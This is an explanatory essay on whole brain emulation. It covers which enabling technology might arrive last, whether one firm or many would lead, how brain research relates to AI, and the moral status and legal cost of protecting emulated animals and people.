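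Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the order of arrival affects how much warning people get. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of the book led by the researcher Katja Grace, adds that the order could affect the social consequences, which Hanson has discussed.

### Which technology comes last?

If sufficient computing power is the last requirement to arrive, emulations of small animals would give people plenty of warning before human emulation, as Sandberg noted. The first human emulation would then be slow and expensive, and would become a competitive worker only as chips got cheaper.

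If modelling comes last, computers keep getting cheaper while emulations keep failing. By the time modellers get a human emulation to work, there is already enough hardware to run many at once. Writers on AI call this unused capacity a hardware overhang.

If scanning is the last technology to arrive, working models and cheap computers will already be available, but few human brains will have been scanned. Sandberg expected that a few brains would then serve as templates for many emulations, so copies of the first people scanned could make up most of the workforce.

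Sandberg measured the difference as "overshoot", the number of emulations that $1 million could run when the first one arrives. He thought a million-dollar emulation would roughly compete with a human worker. When computing came last in his scenarios, the overshoot was between 0.001 and 1. When scanning or modelling came last, it was often in the hundreds, and in extreme cases above 10¹⁶, though he wasn't sure how seriously to take the extreme cases.

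Schons's model doesn't establish which order is more likely. Computing came last in 56 percent of scenarios, modelling in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. With a different dataset on computing, modelling came last in 51 percent, computing in 32 percent and scanning in 17 percent. Current trends suggest that modelling or scanning will come last. At Schons's early date for a human emulation, the late 2040s, running one might cost about $40 an hour, already less than many professionals charge.

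### Two illustrative timelines

The dates below are illustrative, not predictions. In both timelines, running costs halve every two years from their 2026 level and emulations think at human speed. In the first, each neuron needs 500 compartments, so a human emulation would cost $460,000 an hour at 2026 prices. In the second, five compartments are enough and the 2026 price is $40,000 an hour, but nobody works out the update rules until 2050. By then, someone has scanned several human brains.

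| | Computing last | Modelling last |
|---|---|---|
| First working mouse | 2036 | 2050 |
| First working human | 2040 | 2051 |
| Hourly cost of the first human emulation | $3,600 | $7 |
| Emulations that $1 billion a year could run | 32 | 16,500 |
| Emulations undercut a $200-an-hour professional | 2048 | 2051 |
| Warning after the mouse | 12 years | 1 year |

In the first timeline, the 2040 emulation would be a major scientific achievement but would have almost no effect on wages. Governments would have eight more years to decide who may own copies and how to tax their work. In the second timeline, emulations could compete for most office jobs within a year of the first convincing mouse emulation.

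But the second timeline assumes that somebody would spend billions of dollars scanning human brains before any mouse emulation worked, without knowing whether the scans had captured the right molecules. Investors would more likely wait for a working mouse emulation. The human scan would then add several years of warning, but hardware would keep getting cheaper during those years, so the eventual jump would be larger. One suitable brain would be enough to start it, because employers could copy the emulation.

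### Copying a finished design

Grace thinks emulation is unusually likely to bring an abrupt jump in what technology can do. Most technologies improve gradually because people design them piece by piece. With emulation, she writes in the reading group, people would be "stealing" a design that evolution has already finished. She compares this to picking the lock on an advanced civilisation's nanotechnology. Better tools would give people none of the nanotechnology until the lock opened, when they would get all of it at once.

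Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that there is a continuum between copying a brain in detail and learning useful principles from it. As researchers understood more, they could make emulations cheaper to run, reproduce particular human abilities or improve other kinds of AI. Some of these advances would be useful before an emulation was cheap enough to replace people.

But Christiano also guessed that emulation was especially likely to cause a big jump if it arrived when neuroscience was poor but imaging and computing were good. His argument implies that this is somewhat unlikely, because progress in neuroscience would speed up AI first. Grace answered that emulation would still rely heavily on copying along most of the continuum. She changed her analogy to many locked boxes, which people could use only if they were good enough at picking locks and understood enough about nanotechnology.

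Another participant offered the Human Genome Project as a precedent. Its researchers spent most of their time improving the technology and sequenced the largest share of the genome in the final year. This shows that a project can look stuck until near its end. The precedent is weaker evidence that the economic effect of emulation would be sudden, because the finished genome sequence couldn't replace workers.

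Grace and Christiano were mostly discussing a jump in capability, which needn't cause a jump in output. In the computing-last timeline, the first human emulation is the kind of jump Grace describes, but hardly anyone would hire it at $3,600 an hour. The economy would change abruptly only if the hardware were also cheap.

### What a working animal would signal

A verified emulation of a fly or fish larva would show that modellers can turn a wiring map and recordings into a working brain, but not that researchers can infer how neurons behave in a brain too large to record. A mouse emulation would be much better evidence of that, especially if it learned as mice do.

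Investors would probably react first. In *Emulations Go Foom* ("foom" is slang for a sudden, runaway increase in capability), Hanson (2008) imagined how they would assess a project with a 1 percent chance of success. Exclusive rights to an emulation that cost less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars, so society might gain even from a trillion-dollar attempt. Hanson doubted that anyone could raise that much, because there are too many "smart-looking idiots making crazy claims". He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars.

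A verified mouse emulation would help investors identify the serious projects. Suppose the winner could expect $1 trillion in profit. A 1 percent chance of winning would justify spending $10 billion, probably less than a human emulation would cost. If the mouse raised that chance to 20 percent, investors could justify spending $200 billion. But if AI already did most of the work and the expected profit were only $50 billion, a 20 percent chance would justify just $10 billion, and the mouse might attract little money.

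Rivals would also learn from the announcement, since they could abandon approaches that looked less promising. This gives a company a reason not to prove its claim properly. The most convincing proof would list everything the company fitted and the data it used, which competitors could use. A blind test would reveal less, because the company could submit predictions without sharing the model.

The public would have good reason to be sceptical of emulation claims. Millions of people saw Eon's claim to have uploaded a fly in 2026, and neuroscientists promptly disputed it. A company with a real mouse emulation would probably release a similar video. Investors and governments can pay for independent tests, but voters mostly see the video and the dispute that follows. Many people might not believe in emulation until they could talk to one, and in the modelling-last timeline, waiting until then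 would leave almost no time to pass laws.

### Should an elephant come before a human?

A commenter in *Superintelligence 27*, a later session of the reading group, suggested emulating a peaceful species such as the elephant. Elephants are intelligent herbivores that don't make war, whereas a human emulation might inherit the violent tendencies of humans.

The elephant's size is a serious problem. Its brain has three times as many neurons as a human's and roughly three and a half to four times the volume. If a one-year human scan needs $3.4 billion of light-sheet microscopes, an elephant scan needs $12 billion to $14 billion. Much of that would be spent on scanning the cerebellum, which holds most of an elephant's neurons, rather than the cortex. Another commenter recalled that the elephant's cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours.

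Elephants aren't especially peaceable, either. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that they kill hundreds of people a year, though he thought there were at most 30,000 elephants, and there are closer to 450,000. Even with the larger population, 500 deaths a year would be one for every 900 elephants, while people commit roughly one homicide a year for every 18,000 people. Many of the elephants are frightened or defending themselves, but a frightened emulation with great power could still be dangerous.

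The purpose of emulating an elephant is also unclear. A marmoset or macaque would be a better rehearsal for a human scan because it is smaller and more closely related to us. An emulated elephant couldn't follow written instructions or explain what it was doing, which would limit its use as a worker. A project that wanted a gentle mind could scan a person whose friends and colleagues have seen them be gentle for decades.

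### One leading firm or many?

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson expected most emulation projects to fail within a decade, because few investors tolerate losses for longer. He thought one project would eventually produce a clearly sane and cooperative emulation. He couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected competitors to be at most about a year behind.

The leader would then simplify the emulation to cut costs, checking that it stayed sane. Hanson expected the first few orders of magnitude of savings to come easily and the rest to come from thousands of small improvements. The first firm to build an emulation might not be the first to sell one or to make it very cheap. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept the product. The winner could earn trillions, and its country might dominate the world as Britain once did, but Hanson didn't expect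 a takeover.

Shulman disagreed in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, published the same day. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, he argued, the leading project can use emulations to improve emulation. He described progress with three quantities:

*ds/dt = h·e(s)*

Here *s* is the research done so far, in researcher-years, *h* is the project's hardware, and *e* is efficiency, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. If efficiency rises in proportion to past research (*e = c·s*, where *c* is a constant), research doubles every ln 2/(*h·c*) years, so ten times the hardware cuts the doubling time to a tenth. If efficiency rises more slowly than that, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if it rises faster, each takes less time until the project runs out of improvements to find.

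Shulman expected a government to seize the technology and give the project much of the country's computing, enough for many millions of copies. Running that many would require cheap hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 human emulations, and a billion-dollar project might already employ more people than that. In the modelling-last timeline, however, $100 billion a year would pay for 1.65 million emulated researchers. Whether Shulman or the paper is right therefore depends largely on the order of arrival.

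Hanson also objected that a firm using its own emulations for research gives up the rent others would have paid for them, so they aren't really cheaper for that firm. Shulman replied that selling early would risk leaking the design, while keeping it secret would give the leader a far higher return on research than anyone else. Shulman has the better argument, at least while the secret lasts, because even though forgone rent is a real cost, rivals who can't rent emulations at any price are still at a disadvantage.

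Hanson thought that secrets would leak and leads would stay short, as they did among early farmers and industrialists. AI has so far developed more as he expected, with several companies producing comparable models and governments leaving them in private hands.

Publishing the designs would favour many firms over one. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively recommended open science and free software for brain emulation. They thought openness would make the technology safer if people could secure the computers that run emulations, but might make it more dangerous if those computers were hopelessly insecure. Even if the designs were kept secret, weak security would spread the technology to people its developers would not have chosen, because a stolen copy can be put to work immediately.

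### Could brain research produce AI first?

All of this assumes that brain research leads to emulations, but it might lead to AI instead. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom worried that attempts at emulation would produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying an individual brain.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues for this in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). He thinks modellers will have to understand what the brain's circuits do before they can make an emulation work. Anyone with that understanding could build a brain-like AI without scanning a particular person. Even if emulations came first, Byrnes would expect brain-like AI to follow within a couple of years.

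One of his examples is milk release in nursing mammals. Every few minutes during suckling, certain neurons release a burst of the hormone oxytocin together. An engineer who knew this could program the bursts directly. Reproducing them from the properties of the cells took researchers decades, partly because the neurons coordinate through chemicals released from their dendrites, which usually receive signals.

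Another example is how animals learn to avoid a food that made them ill hours after they ate it. A new taste starts two chemical processes in certain neurons after 15 to 30 minutes. One ends after about three hours and the other after about eight. A researcher who tested these neurons for a few seconds at a time would miss both.

Hanson holds the opposite view, in a passage from *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes. He argues that the brain's main function is to process signals, so evolution should have kept those signals fairly separate from the other processes in its cells. If modellers can reproduce how each type of cell handles signals, and connect the cells correctly, the whole brain should work even if nobody understands it. Hanson cites artificial ears and eyes as evidence. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the patient's living brain learns to interpret the device's signals,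 while an emulation has no living brain to make up for the modellers' mistakes.

The fly model by Shiu and colleagues partly supports Hanson. It predicted feeding and grooming from wiring and simple neurons, without anyone programming the behaviour. But most of Byrnes's examples involve slow chemistry or lasting changes inside cells, which the fly model leaves out. Copying without understanding may therefore be enough for a frozen emulation. An emulated worker that has to remember this morning's meeting probably requires more of the understanding Byrnes describes, which would give AI developers more to borrow.

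A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed avoiding most of the neuroscience by filling a mouse laboratory with cameras and sensors, then training a neural network to make a virtual mouse behave like the real ones. This would produce a simulation, and the method for making it would be an advance in AI.

### What changes if AI arrives first

Researchers have since advanced AI a long way without first understanding the brain. This weakens Byrnes's argument as a forecast of how AI will arrive but strengthens his conclusion that emulations won't go long without competition from AI.

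Bostrom thought that if emulations came before AI, the transition to AI would be less explosive because many fast emulations would already exist. The same reasoning applies if AI comes first, because emulations would then join an economy that already has plenty of cheap digital workers.

AI could also change which technology comes last. If AI solves modelling and scanning by 2034, and running costs have halved every two years since 2026, a human emulation would still cost $2,500 an hour. Emulations would then start out expensive and get cheaper over many years, as in the computing-last timeline. Millions of emulated workers could arrive suddenly only if modelling stayed unsolved until hardware was cheap, which is less likely if AI is good at research.

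*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is pessimistic about whether funders could put emulation back ahead of AI. A billion dollars would be roughly 10 to 50 times what emulation research now receives in a year, but such a small field would need years to hire people and build laboratories. The memo estimates that investing $100 million before human-level AI arrives would bring emulation forward by at most about nine days, because AI would soon redo most of the work.

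An international ban on further AI development could give emulations time to catch up. Suppose they need *T* months to build, the ban has a constant monthly chance *h* of collapsing, and early investment saves *Δ* months. The chance that the time saved makes the difference is about

*h·Δ·e^(−h·T)*

The investment helps most when *h* = 1/*T*. With *T* at 12 months and *Δ* at 0.3, the benefit is 0.9 percent. The investment helps less if the ban is very stable, because the ban would last long enough anyway, or if it is very unstable, because it would collapse too soon.

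## Would moral status limit the use of emulated animals and people?

Hanson's economy depends on employers being free to start, copy and delete emulations. The earlier research would need the same freedom, because modellers will probably run many faulty mouse emulations before they get a good one. If emulations can suffer or hold rights, governments might forbid some of these uses and make the rest more expensive. That would raise the price of emulated work and could change which brains people emulate first. Lawmakers would have to decide without knowing whether emulations are conscious, because behaviour can't show it.

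### Sandberg's principle of analogy

Sandberg proposed a "principle of analogy" in a 2014 paper. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his principle that researchers should assume an emulation may have whatever mental properties its original had and "treat it correspondingly".

Under the principle, researchers who aren't sure whether emulated mice feel pain should act as if they might. In the talk *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, Sandberg (2015) suggested that an experiment too painful for a real animal may also be too painful for its emulation. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes him as saying that pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves "the same cruel impulse" as pinching a real one's. This second argument is about the researcher's character, so it would apply even if the emulated mouse felt nothing.

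The principle would change very little for flies. Researchers breed, gas and dissect real flies with hardly any legal limits, and even the strictest laboratory standards do little to protect invertebrates, according to an article on MacSurfer. If biologists became convinced that flies feel pain, emulated flies would gain protection along with real ones.

Researchers would have to justify painful experiments on an emulated mouse and relieve its pain during surgery. Sandberg suggests virtual painkillers, or leaving out the pain system. Neither would help a company test a painkiller, and a mouse that can't feel pain may not behave like a normal one.

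Emulated monkeys would be more expensive. US law requires laboratories to look after the psychological well-being of primates, which usually means giving them company. An emulated macaque alone in an empty virtual room would fail that standard. Scaling the mouse's running cost by neuron count gives roughly $2,400 to $4,600 an hour for a macaque, and a companion would double that. Developers might then skip the monkey, losing the best rehearsal for a human emulation, and go straight to a human volunteer, who can consent and describe what feels wrong.

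In *Ethics of brain emulation*, an online discussion of Sandberg's draft, one reader couldn't take the paper seriously because it discussed suffering in software without defining suffering. Another replied that the standard medical definition of pain also relies on the idea of an unpleasant experience, which someone who had never had one might not understand. This is a fair reply, since vets treat pain in dogs without a better definition. But vets can rely on the biology that dogs share with people, which an emulation lacks.

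The other objection was that people raise billions of animals for food, so worrying about a few in laboratories gets the priorities wrong. That may be true, but it doesn't make harming emulations acceptable.

A bigger problem is that the principle ignores the live animals that emulations could spare. Suppose there is a chance *p* that an emulated mouse feels what a real one would, and researchers run *n* emulated mice for each live mouse they spare. Expected suffering falls if

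*p × n < 1*

If *p* is 10 percent, the switch reduces expected suffering as long as researchers run fewer than ten emulated mice for each live one. They are unlikely to run more than that at today's prices. With cheap hardware, the switch could increase expected suffering, because researchers might run thousands of emulated mice in experiments they would never have done on live animals.

### When an emulation goes wrong

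The principle is hardest to apply to a faulty emulation, because no healthy animal corresponds to it. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) describes warnings by several philosophers that engineering errors could cause suffering on an enormous scale without researchers noticing. One of them, Thomas Metzinger, wants to ban all research on artificial consciousness.

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds a human emulation, Emma, by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, then adjusts her by trial and error. At first her mind is too disordered to have beliefs. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she is in a state like dreaming or psychosis, plausibly with emotions and conscious thoughts. She needs about another million years to become coherent. Until then, much of her brain activity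 is outside the normal human range, so neuroscientists may not be able to tell whether she is suffering.

The durations are invented. At today's running cost of $40,000 an hour, a million years would cost $350 trillion, so real developers would have to find faults much faster. But the worry doesn't depend on such long periods.

The risk of suffering is probably greatest after the first attempts, when an emulation works well enough to feel something but cannot yet show it. The early ones may carry less risk because a network with serious errors will often fall silent or fire uncontrollably, and people usually lose consciousness during a seizure that affects the whole brain.

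### The case that software feels nothing

If computer models of brains can't be conscious, none of this would matter for the emulations' own sake. Mineault says that "virtual fly brains are not conscious", but he is writing about today's crude models and doesn't argue that a faithful emulation would also lack consciousness.

Chomanski summarises a more general argument by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, that consciousness might depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms, and on the material that does the converting. If so, an emulation that reproduced every spike could still lack experience. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a related view, that the more a system resembles living organisms, the better a candidate it is for consciousness. An emulation is a mixed case on this view, because it copies the brain's wiring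 but has no metabolism.

On the other side, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that two beings can deserve different moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way. They think some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any such way. Mandelbaum could reply that biology is the relevant difference, which brings the argument back to consciousness.

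Bradley and Saad try to avoid settling whether Emma is conscious and has moral interests, but they think it would be reasonable to put the chance at 50 percent or more. They consider it unreasonable to put the chance that her interests matter as much as a human's below 1 percent. Even at 1 percent, mistreating a million copies of her would be like mistreating 10,000 people in expectation. They note that nobody would let an airline impose a risk that high on its passengers.

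This is a good argument for precautions that take little money or effort, but a less convincing one for a ban, which could delay medical research and other benefits. The 1 percent floor is also a judgement that a committed sceptic could reject.

### Sympathy for a simulated fly

The fly demonstrations of September 2026 gave a small preview of how people might respond to emulated animals. Programmers made the virtual fly trade cryptocurrency, and the Doom version stimulated the fly's punishment cells whenever the player took damage. Mineault mentions a Reddit user who worried that people were torturing the fly. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes commenters who compared the Minecraft fly to *The Matrix* and one who felt sorry for a fly that couldn't smell anything. Huxiu reports that people involved in the projects replied that the digital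 fly has no feelings.

Webb (2026) admits to "moral queasiness" about the games in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*. He thinks the model is unlikely to be sentient and that stopping would be absurd, given how many real flies scientists have killed. The lack of respect bothers him because he wonders what people will do when the connectome comes from a cat or a baby. Downes (2026), commenting on Webb's post, asks readers to imagine copying their nephew's connectome, or their own.

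Some people posting online felt sorry for the fly, even though many of the demonstrations barely used its connectome. A few posts can't show what the public thinks, but these people were reacting to what they saw on the screen. A far more accurate mouse, running in a data centre without a visible body, might get less sympathy. Companies therefore have more to gain from preventing the appearance of suffering than from preventing suffering itself, a point Bradley and Saad make about Emma's developers.

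### Is cheap emulated labour exploitation?

In Bradley and Saad's story, the company eventually sells Emma's work without paying her. It resets her to her most productive states, and finds that she does office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. It also splits problems among copies that exist only long enough to solve one part. Bradley and Saad count exploitation among ten wrongs, which also include destroying copies, deceiving them and denying them any political say.

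The company could reply that it gives Emma a pleasant life or designs her to love her job. Bradley and Saad doubt that customers would pay for a pleasant life, since many shoppers prefer cheaper meat to meat from animals that lived well. They also think her consent would mean little, because the company shaped the values behind it. Even a market wage might not be fair if she couldn't look for another job or easily access the money.

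Hanson's emulated lawyer agrees beforehand to be copied, which puts her in a better position than Emma. This answers much of the consent objection, but each copy would still depend on whoever controls its hardware. Chomanski calls someone extremely vulnerable if they can get something essential from only one person, who is free to withhold it. Caplan expects owners to use that power to enslave emulations.

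Sandberg's remedy is to give emulations legal protection, or ownership of the hardware they run on. Ownership needn't raise the price of their work, because the hardware costs the same whoever owns it, but emulations would need the money to buy it.

Chomanski prefers competition among private agencies, which emulations would pay for protection and could leave if the service was poor. This could fail in the economy Hanson predicts, where wages fall to the cost of running an emulation and leave nothing to spend on protection. It also wouldn't work for animals, which can't sign contracts. Chomanski suggests letting people sue on an abused animal's behalf and keep part of the damages.

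### What current law covers

No law appears to protect brain emulations specifically. Chomanski discusses a proposal to extend the US Animal Welfare Act to emulated animals. The Act excludes farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most, so an emulated mouse might gain no protection from being treated like a real one. British and EU rules on animal experiments cover mice, but only living ones.

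Some laws could stand in the way of protecting emulated people. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 barred the recognition of artificial intelligence as a legal person, and courts haven't decided whether those bans cover emulated humans. The EU's main privacy law may not help either, because it doesn't apply to the dead and the scan kills the person, though EU countries can add their own rules.

### What three rules would cost

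The table assumes that hardware has become cheap enough to run a human emulation for $40 an hour.

| Rule | Example | Cost without the rule | Cost with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare standard: a 40-hour week | One hour of work | $40 | $168 |
| Right to continued running | A two-hour job by a new copy | $80 | about $880,000 |
| Right to storage instead | The same job | $80 | about $22,000 |
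| No copying without consent | One hour of work | $40 | $40 plus a fee to the original |

**Welfare standards.** An employer with no rules to follow could pause emulations whenever they weren't working, or keep restarting them from a rested state. A standard that gave them free time would require the employer to pay for hours when they did no work:

*cost per working hour = c × (1 + a) / w*

*c* is the running cost, *w* is the share of running time the emulation spends working, and *a* is the extra cost of inspections and decent virtual surroundings. With a 40-hour week, *w* is 40/168, so even if *a* is zero, work costs 4.2 times as much as it would if the emulation worked nonstop.

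In the simple growth model used earlier, with capital's share at 40 percent, making each emulated worker 4.2 times as expensive raises human workers' wages by nearly 80 percent. It also slows growth, so an economy that would have doubled every month would take about 2.4 months to double.

**A right to continued running.** This would be by far the most expensive rule, because anyone who started a copy would have to support it indefinitely. If a copy costs *C* a year, running costs fall at a rate *p* and the interest rate is *i*, the employer must set aside

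*C / (i + p)*

At $40 an hour, *C* is $350,000. With 5 percent interest and costs that halve every two years (*p* is about 35 percent), the total is about $880,000. Hanson's plumber, who makes a thousand copies each morning, could not afford even the first day's copies.

The rule would also end most research on emulated mice. At 2026 prices, each mouse would need an endowment of roughly $600,000 to $1.1 million, far more than the cost of a six-week trial. Sandberg's principle doesn't require endowments for mice, since researchers may painlessly kill real ones. For humans, though, the principle could produce what he calls emulation "patients", which nobody may switch off even though they are faulty, use a lot of computing power and have no realistic chance of a cure. Running one patient would cost $350 million a year at today's estimated $40,000 an hour.

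Storing an emulation is a cheaper compromise. Two petabytes of hard disks, enough for a compressed human emulation, cost about $22,000. Aaronson (2013) offers some support for storage in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. He thinks the main wrong in deleting an emulation would be the loss of something irreplaceable, so deleting one of several copies would matter much less than deleting the last. But deleting a copy would still erase its own experiences since its last save. A stored emulation also isn't living its life. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg has asked whether emulations should have a right to run in real time, so they can take part in ordinary society.

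**A ban on copying without consent** would add no hardware cost, but the person copied could charge a fee. Competition between willing people would keep the fee low for ordinary skills, though the world's best surgeon could charge much more. The ban might increase the supply of emulations, because more people would volunteer for a scan if they trusted the law to stop strangers from copying them. Enforcement would be difficult. Sandberg warns that illicit copying might be undetectable and suggests encryption and tamper-resistant hardware, which would add some cost. Animals can't consent, so a literal version of the ban would stop researchers from running identical copies of an emulated mouse.

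### Would the work move abroad?

Much of the work done by emulations could move abroad, because an emulated accountant can serve clients from a data centre in any country. The right to continued running would give companies the strongest reason to leave. The consent rule would give them the weakest, except for companies that rely on stolen copies. Mouse emulations could move first, since each needs only tens of chips. On today's hardware, fewer countries could host a human emulation, and hiding one would be much harder.

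A country could ban the sale of products made using emulations. Since 2013 the EU has banned the sale of cosmetics tested on animals, even if the tests took place elsewhere. Such a ban would be harder to enforce on emulated office work, because a customs officer can't tell whether an emulation, a human or an AI wrote a report.

Moving could also help emulations if they were allowed to decide for themselves. Chomanski imagines countries competing to offer them good conditions in return for their taxes. Bradley and Saad worry that a company could treat Emma well in one country but be unable to stop others from using her in places where she has no rights. The outcome depends largely on whether the emulation or its owner chooses where it runs.

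Employers might not need to move if AI could do the same job. A welfare rule that made emulations four times as expensive would then mostly push employers towards AI, unless lawmakers protected AI systems too. Bradley and Saad think advanced AI systems that show plausible signs of consciousness would raise the same moral problems.
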